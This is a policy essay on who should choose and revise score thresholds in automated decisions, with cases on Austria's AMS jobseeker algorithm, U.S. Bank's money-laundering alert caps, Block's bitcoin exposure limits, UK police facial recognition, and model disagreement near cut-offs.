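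The AMS's account is more convincing. With a calibrated score, the company's rule puts the cut-off at the base rate, here the share of jobseekers who do find such work. This is because the rule in effect gives an error more weight the rarer the group it affects, and a cut-off at the base rate gives the lowest weighted total of errors. The model had 96 variants for people with different records and lengths of unemployment, and the newly unemployed surely find work more often than people who have been out of work for four years. The company's rule should therefore have produced different cut-offs for different variants, but the AMS used the same two for all of them.

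Steering doubtful cases towards more help was humane, and it was plainly a judgement about which error is worse. But the way the AMS measured accuracy made this choice look better than it was. The AMS counted no errors in the middle group, reasoning that it had made no prediction about those people. Widening that group would therefore tend to raise the measured accuracy, no matter how much money the AMS spent on people who did not need help.

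The AMS also had an interest in where the lower cut-off fell. Slides from AMS (2020) show that its training target for that year covered only the middle group, and that its indicators for successful support and length of unemployment left out the low group. Raising the 25% cut-off would have removed more hard-to-place people from those indicators. Even if this did not influence the choice, an agency should not decide alone whose results count towards its own targets.

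The plan had a more basic fault that no cut-off could fix, because the score predicted who would find work when the AMS needed to know who would benefit from help. Eppel and colleagues simulated the grouping for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017, using cut-offs of 55% and 30% to reproduce the size of the AMS's groups. They then compared people who had entered support programmes with similar people who had not. Wage subsidies and job-creation schemes improved the prospects of the low group more than those of the middle group. Training by outside providers was the only support for which a shift towards the middle group might have made spending more effective. All the relevant bodies, including the labour ministry, had approved the system before anyone tested which groups benefited most from support.

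The legal dispute was about data protection and never settled who should choose the cut-offs. Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before the AMS could make it compulsory for advisers, and a court lifted the ban that December. The supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that ruling two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It held that the employment service act was clear enough to let the AMS use personal data to estimate a person's prospects. But under the SCHUFA ruling, a score that largely determined the person's group was itself an automated decision, and the act had no provision allowing such decisions.

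The case went back to the lower court, which ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court found advisers were allowed, and even obliged, to depart from the score when their own assessment differed. The court also recorded that the low group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures. This is a share of the number of measures, not of spending, and the excluded measures were expensive specialised courses. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

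The AMS won in court too late to save the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete the system's data in 2020, lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested, and will not revive the system.

### Delegation and fettering

Public law limits who can choose a threshold, even when the choice complies with data protection law. A legislature can usually delegate details but not the main policy choice. The EU treaties, for example, reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature and let it delegate the rest to the Commission, which is why the fraud rates are in an annex. Austria's employment service act, reproduced in Jusline's *§ 6 AMSG Aufgaben*, makes an administrative board responsible for supervising the AMS's management and deciding matters of labour-market policy. A cut-off that moves subsidies from one group of jobseekers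 to another seems to be a decision for that board rather than a statistician.

Letting a contractor set the threshold is riskier still. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), England's Court of Appeal held that a board with the power to suspend dockers could not leave suspensions to a port manager. An agency that lets a contractor decide whose benefits to stop is open to the same objection. The agency may take the contractor's advice, but an official with the power to stop benefits should approve the threshold and record the reasons.

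A different rule applies when a statute gives officials discretion. They may adopt a policy for using it, but they must not "fetter" it by refusing to consider exceptions. The leading English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), concerned a numerical threshold. The government could give grants for new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25. It refused British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because officials could have a fixed policy as long as they were willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

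By the same reasoning, an agency with discretion over hardship payments could normally refuse people who score above 0.7, if it was willing to consider exceptions. But British Oxygen knew both the £25 limit and the price of a cylinder, so it could argue that the limit made no sense for bulk purchases. A claimant who knows neither the score nor the threshold cannot make a similar argument. The agency would have to tell claimants enough about the policy for them to argue for an exception.

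The rule against fettering discretion matters less for a threshold that only selects cases for review, because the official who reads the file can still decide either way. The rule does not justify a threshold that replaces a finding of fact, because the agency has no discretion to structure when it finds facts.

### When a threshold needs public notice

In the United States, a federal agency must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments if the rule will bind the public. It can issue interpretations, internal procedures and statements of policy without doing so. Agencies therefore have a reason to describe their thresholds as interpretations.

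It is hard for an agency to justify a specific number as an interpretation of a general rule. *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996) concerned a dealer in lions and tigers whose outer fence was six feet high. The published regulation required only sound enclosures that contained the animals, but an internal memo required an eight-foot fence. A federal appeals court held that the department could not derive eight feet, rather than seven and a half or nine, by interpreting the regulation. The department had made a new rule and should have consulted on it. A threshold of 0.7 for stopping a benefit would fail the same test if an agency presented it as an interpretation of a general rule.

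An agency can more easily set a threshold without public consultation if it uses the threshold only to choose whom to check. In *American Hospital Association v. Bowen* (1987), a federal appeals court let the health department tell its reviewers, without public consultation, which hospital cases to concentrate on, because the instructions did not change the standards that hospitals had to meet. The distinction between choosing whom to check and changing the standards they must meet is similar to the one between investigating and imposing a sanction.

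Arkansas did not follow its own rules on public notice when it changed how it allocates home care. The state pays for carers who help disabled people at home, and nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. Many people lost hours of care. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the system because the people who sued were likely to prove that the state had not given proper public notice of the change. A trial court later made the order permanent.

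The Arkansas algorithm did not estimate a probability, but the boundaries between its groups worked like thresholds, so a small difference in someone's answers could change their care. The state could have adopted the same system after proper notice, because the supreme court did not rule that the groups were medically wrong or that a computer may never allocate care. Even so, notice would have given nurses and patients a chance to point out bad allocations before anyone lost a carer.

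### Technical setting or policy?

People who run models often describe the threshold as a technical setting, and sometimes they are right. Suppose an agency retrains its model, and the new version scores every claim 10 percent lower. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.63 would keep the same claims flagged, and no board would need to debate it. Leaving it at 0.7 would change the policy, because the agency would flag fewer claims without anyone deciding to.

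Changing the balance of errors requires a judgment about fairness. In the invented example of 100,000 claims, moving from threshold B to threshold A catches 600 more frauds and flags 3,920 more honest claimants. A statistician can work out those numbers, but statistical training does not help anyone decide whether the exchange is fair. Giving equal weight to two error rates, as in the rule that Synthesis Forschung described, is also a decision about what each error is worth, even though the rule sounds neutral because it contains no prices.

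This suggests that a body with public authority should decide what action the score triggers and how much of each error is tolerable, and that specialists should find a threshold within those limits. The invented agency's board, for example, might require the model to flag no more than 1% of honest claims and catch at least 40% of frauds. Threshold B meets both requirements. If the board wanted to catch 70% of frauds with the same 1% limit, no threshold on this model would work, and the specialists would have to tell the board so instead of choosing which limit to break.

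The EU's payment rules come close to this arrangement, but they limit only fraud. The arrangement also depends on random checks, because without them the agency cannot tell whether it is missing more fraud than its limit allows.

### Publishing the errors but not the number

Agencies commonly object that a published threshold would help people evade it, which is why Germany keeps the details of its tax-risk systems secret. The objection is weaker when the threshold applies to a score than when it applies to something people control, such as the size of a payment. A fraudster who learns that the threshold is 0.7 gains little without knowing their own score or what would lower it. Someone who can send hundreds of small payments and see which ones the bank stops may find the limit by experiment, even if the bank doesn't publish it.

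The objection that people will manipulate their scores if they know the cut-offs hardly applies to a system like Austria's, where the cut-offs were public. Jobseekers cannot change their age, and few would give up a job to look less employable.

Where secrecy is justified, an agency can withhold the threshold and publish its consequences. The invented agency could report that threshold B flags about 1,780 of every 100,000 claims, that 980 of these are honest, and that it misses about 1,200 frauds. It could add what happens to a flagged claim, who approved the threshold and when, and why they accepted 980 wrongful flags. A fraudster could not learn from this how to get a lower score. Everyone else would have more to debate than if the agency published only "0.7", because they could not work out from that number alone how many honest people are flagged.

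English law is similar. In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the Home Office had a published policy on detaining foreign prisoners after their sentences but secretly applied a much harsher one. The UK Supreme Court held this unlawful. It accepted that a department need not publish every detail, but said people must be able to learn enough to make informed representations. To do that, most claimants would need to know the action, the reasons for it and how to correct the facts more than they would need to know the threshold. An agency that published only its error rates would not meet this standard, because error rates do not help people argue their own cases.

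Somebody outside the agency also has to see the threshold to confirm that the published error figures belong to the one in use. And the agency has to be willing to document its models. When epicenter.works asked the AMS for the weights in its other model variants, the AMS replied that documenting them would cost about €4,500, less than 2% of the €237,143 it had paid to develop the model.

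## What counts as a good reason for moving a threshold?

Organisations often have cause to revisit an approved threshold. Criminals change their methods, investigators leave, a supplier updates the model, or a test finds more errors than expected. Some organisations then move the threshold and others keep it, and the reasons for either choice can be good or bad. An American bank, a payments company and the British police have all left fairly full records of what they did and why.

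### Five hundred alerts a month

U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, began using a commercial program called SearchSpace in 2004 to look for money laundering. Each month the program scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer, added up the scores for each account, and raised alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. An investigator then decided whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report.

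The vendor recommended a fixed number of alerts a month instead of a threshold tied to a level of risk, according to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018). Although the bank was growing, it cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It also ran 22 rules, called queries, on the same data, and capped the number of alerts from the six that usually produced the most. An employee noted that the number of query alerts the bank worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators.

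The bank knew what the query caps were costing, because from 2007 it ran below-threshold testing. The test has four steps:

1. Analysts list the cases just under the limit, which the system would normally ignore.
2. Investigators review a sample of them as they would review ordinary alerts.
3. Analysts calculate the share of the sample that leads to suspicious activity reports.
4. They compare it with the share for ordinary alerts. If the two are similar, the limit is too strict, and they lower it and test again.

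By October 2009, 17 of 47 items just under the limit (36%) had led to reports, compared with 33.5% of ordinary alerts. The sample was small, so the true share could have been between about 24% and 50%. But under the cost formula, ignoring cases with a 36% chance of leading to a report makes sense only if missing a reportable case does less than 1.8 times as much harm as a wasted review. That is hard to believe when a wasted review takes some of an investigator's time and a missed case may involve drug money.

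Later tests were even less reassuring. In the year to November 2011, an average of 50% of the transactions tested led to reports of suspicious activity, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency. These reports record suspicions, not proven crimes, so the figures do not measure laundering, but they show that the limit was not separating suspicious cases from ordinary ones.

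Cases far below a limit may be much less productive than cases just under it. A consultant hired in 2014 estimated that a general cap of 1,000 alerts a month, instead of 500, would have led to 561 more reports from April 2006 to December 2008. The higher cap would have added up to 16,500 alerts, or about 29 for each extra report. The consultant also looked at 68 accounts that had fallen just short of the query limits and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). The query caps were therefore harder to defend, and the bank could have lifted them first.

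Some employees wanted to lower the limits. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and that a regulator could easily argue that the test results meant more reviews were needed. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps. In its complaint, the government called the bank's internal explanation a pretext, and FinCEN concluded that the bank ended the tests because they kept revealing the problem.

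The bank also hid the caps from its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had repeatedly warned it against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. In 2013 employees described the caps in a draft presentation for the chief executive, and the chief compliance officer removed the references.

The bank began to fix its monitoring in 2014, after questions from the OCC. It then rechecked several six-month periods and filed 2,121 late reports on transactions worth more than $700 million. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of these reports to suppressed alerts.

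FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million, the OCC set one of $75 million, and the bank's parent company agreed with prosecutors to forfeit $528 million. These sums overlap because FinCEN accepted $70 million in cash and counted payments to the Justice Department towards the rest. The penalties also covered other failings, such as leaving some money transfers unmonitored.

In 2020 FinCEN imposed a separate $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. FinCEN said two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate. His spokesman replied that LaFontaine had overseen the programme for only part of his time at the bank and had worked hard to comply with the law, according to Fox Business' *Feds hit ex-U.S. Bancorp exec with $450,000 money-laundering fine*.

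### One per cent of a wallet

Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, set thresholds on a bitcoin wallet's exposure, a measure that is not a likelihood. Bitcoin transactions are public, so specialist firms can trace where a wallet's money has come from and gone to. Exposure is the share of the wallet's funds that these firms can link to another group of wallets, such as those connected to terrorism.

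Block used data from two such firms. When using data from one of them, Block's system raised no alert on a payment until the recipient's wallet had more than 1% exposure to terrorism-connected wallets, and did not automatically block the payment until exposure passed 10%. These figures come from the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* of April 2025.

An exposure of 1% means that 1% of the money a wallet has received came from a terrorist group, not that there is a 1% chance the recipient is a terrorist. That share may be almost certain. Suppose one wallet has received $1 million, including $9,000 from a terrorist group, and another has received $100, including $11 from the same group. Under Block's thresholds, a payment to the first wallet, at 0.9% exposure, would go through without an alert, while a payment to the second, at 11%, would be blocked. The cost formula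 cannot justify either threshold, because it needs a probability.

The department objected that sending any amount to terrorism-connected wallets is illegal, so setting the alert threshold above 0% "without a risk-based analysis" to support it fell short of the rules. Although the ban is absolute, the duty to monitor payments is based on risk, and the order's wording seems to allow a threshold above 0% if a company can justify it.

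There is a decent case for requiring a minimum level of exposure to terrorist funds before raising an alert. Money passes through many hands, so a shop's wallet could have slight exposure because one customer among thousands once dealt with a terrorist. Paying that shop is not the same as paying a terrorist. If every trace of exposure raised an alert, investigators might spend most of their time on such shops.

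Block would have needed evidence for that argument. It could have sampled payments to wallets with exposure between zero and 1% and investigated the recipients. If none of 300 recipients turned out to be connected to terrorism, the true share could still be as high as about 1%. If none of 3,000 did, it could still be as high as about 0.1%. Under an absolute ban, even 0.1% might be too much to ignore. A company can use exposure to decide which payments to examine first and how closely, but not to decide how much terrorist financing to allow.

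Block paid $40 million for this and other failings and agreed to have an independent monitor for a year. It settled without admitting the findings, according to Claims Journal (2025), so no court tested the department's reasoning.

### Fewer false faces, fewer leads

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database. The software scores how alike two faces are and returns the photographs whose scores reach a threshold. The score ranks likeness and is not the probability that both pictures show the same person.

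In September 2024 police chiefs learned that tests of their facial recognition technology by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) raised the threshold for a match to reduce this bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the next month. Wilding and Boffey revealed this in December 2025 in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which drew on the council's documents.

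The National Physical Laboratory's full results appeared that same month. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in a test database of about 180,000, and 3,914 for people who did not. The table gives figures from its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

| Threshold | Right person returned | Someone wrongly returned, all searches | Same, white women | Same, Black women |
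|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 seems worthwhile here, since it removes most false matches and loses few correct ones. The strictest setting, 0.90, eliminates the false matches, which were unequal across racial groups, but introduces unequal misses. At that setting, the software finds 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and only 87% of Black subjects.

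The Home Office and the NPCC would not tell the journalists which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a correct match rate of over 99% at the police setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

Real searches are harder than these tests. The laboratory used mostly clear photographs of 401 volunteers, while police often have a blurred frame from a camera, and a correct match from a poor picture may score well below 0.90. The police database is also about a hundred times larger, so it contains more lookalikes.

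The fall from 56% to 14% is ambiguous because the published figures don't separate correct leads from wrong ones. In every 100 searches, 42 fewer produced a lead. The higher threshold spared innocent people and saved officers' time if nearly all of those lost leads pointed to the wrong person, but it let many suspects go unidentified if most were correct. The police could have found out by following up a sample of the lost leads, which is a form of below-threshold testing.

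The police argued that the stricter setting had made "a once effective tactic" much less useful. The NPCC's lead for the database said the reversal was "not taken lightly", according to DESIblitz. The Home Office added that a match is only intelligence, and that a trained operator and an investigator must both check it and look for other evidence before acting. This is a reasonable argument, because a low threshold suits a mild action. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

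Critics doubted that the action was mild enough. Nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted the bias. He called convenience a weak reason for overriding fundamental rights. The association of elected police and crime commissioners attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design (APCC, 2025).

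An official inspection has since weakened the police's case for the lower threshold. In November 2026, the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that matches were intelligence, not evidence. Some did too little checking before acting, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The police had justified the lower threshold by pointing to the human checks, so they needed to know that the checks worked before lowering it.

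A better model could ease the choice between bias and missed suspects. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 of the software when the supplier already offered 5.9, and that the supplier says its upgrades greatly reduced bias. The Home Office has bought a replacement. It reports that tests of the new software showed no significant demographic variation at some settings, though someone will still have to choose one of those settings.

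An organisation can also pause a system instead of moving its threshold. Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after it identified possible accuracy and bias problems. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reported this in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Four tests for a change

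These cases suggest that an organisation that moves a threshold, or keeps one after bad test results, should provide evidence from both sides of the threshold, record its reason, get approval from someone with authority, and notify the overseer.

| | U.S. Bank | Block | UK police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from both sides | Collected, then stopped | No supporting analysis, according to the regulator | Laboratory error rates, but no known check of the lost leads |
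| Recorded reason | Staffing, with a pretext for ending the tests | None that satisfied the regulator | Too few leads |
| Approval | Compliance managers, while the chief executive's briefing left out the caps | Not stated in the order | The police chiefs' council |
| Notice to the overseer | Hidden from the OCC | Found in the regulator's investigation | The ICO learned over a year later |

Most organisations have plenty of evidence about how many of their flags are wrong, because they investigate what they flag. They have hardly any evidence about the cases they miss below the threshold. This tempts managers to raise a threshold whenever false positives annoy staff or customers, since the missed cases never appear in their figures.

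The recorded reason should be specific enough to check later, and it should support the change. For example, "Of 200 leads lost at the higher threshold, 120 identified the right person" would support lowering the threshold. "Forces are getting fewer leads" is easy to check but would not support it, because even a broken system could produce many leads. The record should also give the old and new values, the expected change in each kind of error, and a date to review the decision.

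Approval matters most when the people asking for a change would benefit from it. U.S. Bank's compliance managers saved money by keeping the caps, and kept the problem out of the chief executive's briefing. The British police forces that wanted more leads persuaded a council of police chiefs to lower the threshold again in October 2024. Home Office ministers first heard about the bias that same month, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but it is unclear from the answer whether anyone asked them to approve the change.

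Advance notice of a threshold change gives somebody outside the organisation a chance to object before it takes effect. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it "disappointing" that it had heard about the technology's bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In an emergency, such as a sudden wave of fraud, an organisation may have to change a threshold first and tell its overseer within a few days.

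Overseers also need the power to act on what they hear. The OCC warned U.S. Bank several times over the years before the bank lifted its caps. The British Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out plans, announced in November 2026, for a law on police face recognition and an independent body able to enforce standards. Such a body could require police forces to report threshold changes, though the plans are at an early stage.

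A threshold can meet all four tests and still be wrong. If the police had checked their lost leads and told the ICO in 2024, they might have chosen the same setting. But critics could then have argued about how many suspects and how many innocent people were involved, and the ICO could have stepped in a year earlier.

### When staff are short

Before the U.S. Bank case, FinCEN had told banks that it considered alert caps based on staffing reckless. Capacity still matters, though, because an alert that nobody reads is not much better than no alert. Block had the opposite problem to U.S. Bank, with a backlog of unread alerts that grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. From February 2021 to September 2022, Block took an average of 129 days to get from an alert to a suspicious activity report, which is long enough for a launderer to move a lot of money.

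Suppose a bank's risk-based threshold produces 800 alerts a month, but its 30 investigators can review only 500. If the bank caps alerts at 500, and 36% of the 300 it drops would have led to reports, it misses 108 reports a month, or about 1,300 a year. If it queues those 300 instead, after a year it has 3,600 unread alerts, more than seven months' work. To review all 800 each month, it would need 18 more investigators. At $100,000 each per year, they would cost $1.8 million a year, or about $1,400 for each extra report.

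A board can debate that trade-off, so stating it openly is the honest way to argue from limited capacity. The argument is weak for a large bank, which sets its own budget and has a legal duty to report transactions it has reason to suspect. It is stronger for a benefit agency, whose budget is set by parliament and which usually has no duty to investigate every doubtful claim. The agency should still tell parliament the consequences of the shortage, so that parliament knows what it is choosing when it sets the budget.

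Limited capacity justifies a temporary change better than a permanent one. A bank that loses a third of its investigators might sensibly raise its threshold for three months while it hires. U.S. Bank's shortage was a matter of policy, since it kept its caps for at least five years and made no real effort to enlarge its team.

Even a short-staffed organisation can keep testing its limit. The invented bank could set aside 25 of its 500 monthly reviews for cases just under the limit. If those cases lead to reports as often as ordinary alerts do, as they did at U.S. Bank in 2009, the bank will file as many reports as before. If they lead to far fewer, the bank loses a few reports a month but gains evidence that its limit is set sensibly.

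## Do scores treat like cases alike?

A model has no moods or favourites, so scoring should be more consistent than officials are. But "consistent" can mean at least four things, and a fixed model with a fixed threshold guarantees only some of them.

| Meaning of consistency | Does a fixed model and threshold secure it? |
|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output | Yes, for ordinary scoring models |
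| Similar people get similar results | Not near the threshold |
| The same facts give the same result over time | Only until someone retrains the model or moves the threshold |
| Different offices agree | Yes, if they record the facts in the same way |

The model may give the same claimant different scores depending on which office records their details. For example, one office might record a claimant who sleeps on a friend's sofa as homeless, while another records them as a lodger.

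### Two applicants near 0.70

Suppose a benefit agency suspends payments to applicants who score 0.70 or more. Anna and Ben are in almost the same circumstances, but Anna scores 0.69 and gets her money, while Ben scores 0.71 and does not.

Every fixed cut-off, including the British capital limit, creates a cliff like this. But a gap of 0.02 between two scores may be smaller than the model's error, so it may not reflect a real difference between two cases the way a £2 gap in savings does.

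The agency has little at stake in cases this close. If a wrongful suspension costs £700 and a missed fraud costs £300, the cheapest threshold is 0.70. Suspending Anna would have an expected cost of £217, against £207 for leaving her alone. For Ben the figures are £203 and £213. Reversing either decision would cost an extra £10 on average, but Ben loses his whole benefit if he is suspended.

Now suppose the agency retrains the model and scores move by up to 0.03. Anna's rises to 0.72 and Ben's falls to 0.68, so the agency suspends Anna instead of Ben, even though neither has changed anything. Only people who scored between 0.67 and 0.73 can cross the threshold this way. If 60 applicants cross in each direction, the number of suspensions stays the same, and a manager who sees only monthly totals will not notice that 120 people got a different result.

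Some of those changes will be improvements, since agencies retrain models to make them more accurate. Others come from choices that nobody would think of as policy. *Data as a Lever* (2025) points out that small changes in how developers process their data can significantly affect predictions. Before switching models, an agency can run the old and new ones on the same claims to find out who would be affected. It also needs to record which version scored each claim.

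### Equally accurate models that disagree

Retraining is one case of a wider problem called predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person. Suppose two models are each right about 80 people in 100. Their predictions match for everyone if both are wrong about the same 20 people, but differ for 40 people if the models have no errors in common.

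Different models can predict about equally well from the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In 2020 Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed ways to measure how much such models disagree. In 2024 Cooper and colleagues measured the chance that two models trained by the same procedure, on different samples of data, agree about a person.

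*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) applies these ideas to RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. RisCanvi's ratings inform decisions about parole and sentence conditions. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build alternative models. They kept 78 with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and compared their predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019.

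Two of these models, picked at random, agreed about a person 91% of the time, so replacing one model with another would change the predictions for about 9% of people on average, or roughly 170 people. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people. For the rest, most of whom were close to the threshold, two models disagreed on average about as often as they would if 64 models predicted one outcome and 14 predicted the other.

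The models could have disagreed much more often. If each of the 78 models were wrong about a third of people, and the errors were spread as evenly as possible, 26 models would be wrong about each person. Two models picked at random would then agree only 55% of the time. The Catalan models agreed more often because they mostly made the same mistakes, even though they weighted the same facts very differently.

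The 9% figure may not apply elsewhere. Singh and Castillo note that earlier work often found substantial disagreement on standard datasets, including one from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. They suggest that their models agreed more partly because each had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation. Their models also largely agreed within demographic groups, whereas *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research in which disagreement disproportionately affected minorities.

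*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that for some patients, a medical model's prediction depended on the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made during training. It is hard to give such a patient, or Ben, a good reason for the result. The agency can truthfully tell Ben that its model is as accurate as any it could find, but another equally accurate model might have cleared him.

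### When everyone uses the same model

If one bank's model rejects someone for no good reason, another bank's may accept them. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrariness becomes a serious moral problem when the same model is used so widely that it shuts people out everywhere. In later work, Creel argued that those people could reasonably object if an alternative that places little burden on firms would reduce the exclusion, and she favours firms adding some randomness to their decisions.

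Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the argument as it applies to jobs. Suppose two firms hire one person each from three candidates. Whether or not the firms share a model, one candidate will be left without a job, and if the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being that person. Even if the firms share a model, the second firm can hire someone the first rejected, because the first firm has already hired the candidate it ranked highest.

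Hedden and Raghavan concede that the answer changes if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, since more people would then get jobs when firms use different models. They set this case aside because using more models does not create more jobs. But bank accounts and benefits are not limited in the way jobs are, and decisions about them often use fixed thresholds.

Suppose five banks each refuse an account to 10% of honest applicants, and 100,000 honest people apply to all five. There will be 50,000 wrongful refusals whether or not the banks share a model. If they share one, the same 10,000 people are refused by all five banks and have no bank account. If they use five unrelated models, about 41,000 people get at least one refusal, but only about one person gets five. Five refusals are far more than five times as bad as one, so Creel and Hellman's argument is strong here.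 Real models would fall between these two cases, since banks often rely on similar data.

This argument is weaker when each flag leads only to a brief check, because using separate models would then inconvenience four times as many people. It is also weaker when alerts are capped. If an agency can review only 500 cases, using a different model changes who is reviewed but not how many people are.

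Creel and Hellman's worry applies to a national benefit agency even if no other organisation uses its model, because a refused claimant has nowhere else to apply. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one model than in the combined effects of many.

### Averages, review bands and lotteries

Averaging several models makes scores more stable. If retraining typically moves each model's score by 0.03 in a random direction, the average of nine models moves by only about 0.01, and Anna and Ben would swap places much less often. But averaging does not correct mistakes that all the models share, and the average still needs a threshold. Averaging also makes decisions harder to explain, which is one reason Singh and Castillo prefer another approach.

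One proposal is to give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 equally good models produces, so that a person counts as likely to reoffend only if every model agrees. This follows the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in the defendant's favour. It is called a built-in appeal because it gives people what they could have won by showing that another of the models rated them lower.

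Compared with the basic single model in the study, this rule cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. In the test group, that meant about 200 fewer false positives and 75 more false negatives. The average of the accuracy rates for non-reoffenders and reoffenders barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.6%, so the rule mainly exchanged false positives for false negatives, much as a higher threshold would. That may well be the right choice for prisoners, but it needs the same approval as moving the threshold.

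The agency could also create a review band, in which an official looks at every case between 0.67 and 0.73, the range where retraining might change the result. This replaces one large difference in treatment with two smaller ones, since a person at 0.66 avoids review and a person at 0.74 still loses payments automatically. The reviews also require staff, and they help only if the staff look at the facts afresh.

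Distance from the threshold is a rough guide to who needs review. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes a "conflict ratio", which measures how much equally good models disagree about one person. If a quarter of these models would clear someone who scores 0.80, that case probably needs review more than a case at 0.71 on which all the models agree.

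Agreement between models can be misleading too. Models may all agree about each of two nearly identical applicants and still give them opposite results, according to *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026). An agency can look for this by changing a person's data slightly and scoring it again. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures this as local discrepancy, the average disagreement across many slightly altered copies of a case.

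Lotteries suit mild actions that staff can't take in every case. If 100 claims score between 0.67 and 0.73 and staff can check only 50, the agency could choose 50 at random instead of ranking them by small differences in score. Each claimant would have the same chance of being checked, and the results would show how much fraud there is just below the threshold.

The philosopher John Broome argues that people with equal claims to a good that cannot be divided should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt the second part and think fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Their objection has little force when nobody can tell whose claim is stronger. In practice, people often dislike random decisions, as Singh and Castillo note. A lottery would also be a poor way to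 impose a sanction, since nobody should owe a debt because of a random draw.

### When the same input gives different answers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can give different scores to the same text. If an agency asks one to read a claimant's letter and rate the risk of fraud, it may return 0.69 in the morning and 0.71 in the afternoon for the same letter.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same request should in theory give the same answer.

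In practice, identical cases often get different scores, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes out slightly different depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. Servers handle requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the sums, so a claimant's score could depend on how many other people were using the server. Researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this effect of batch size in 2025 as a common cause of varying answers, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). The rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied they can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

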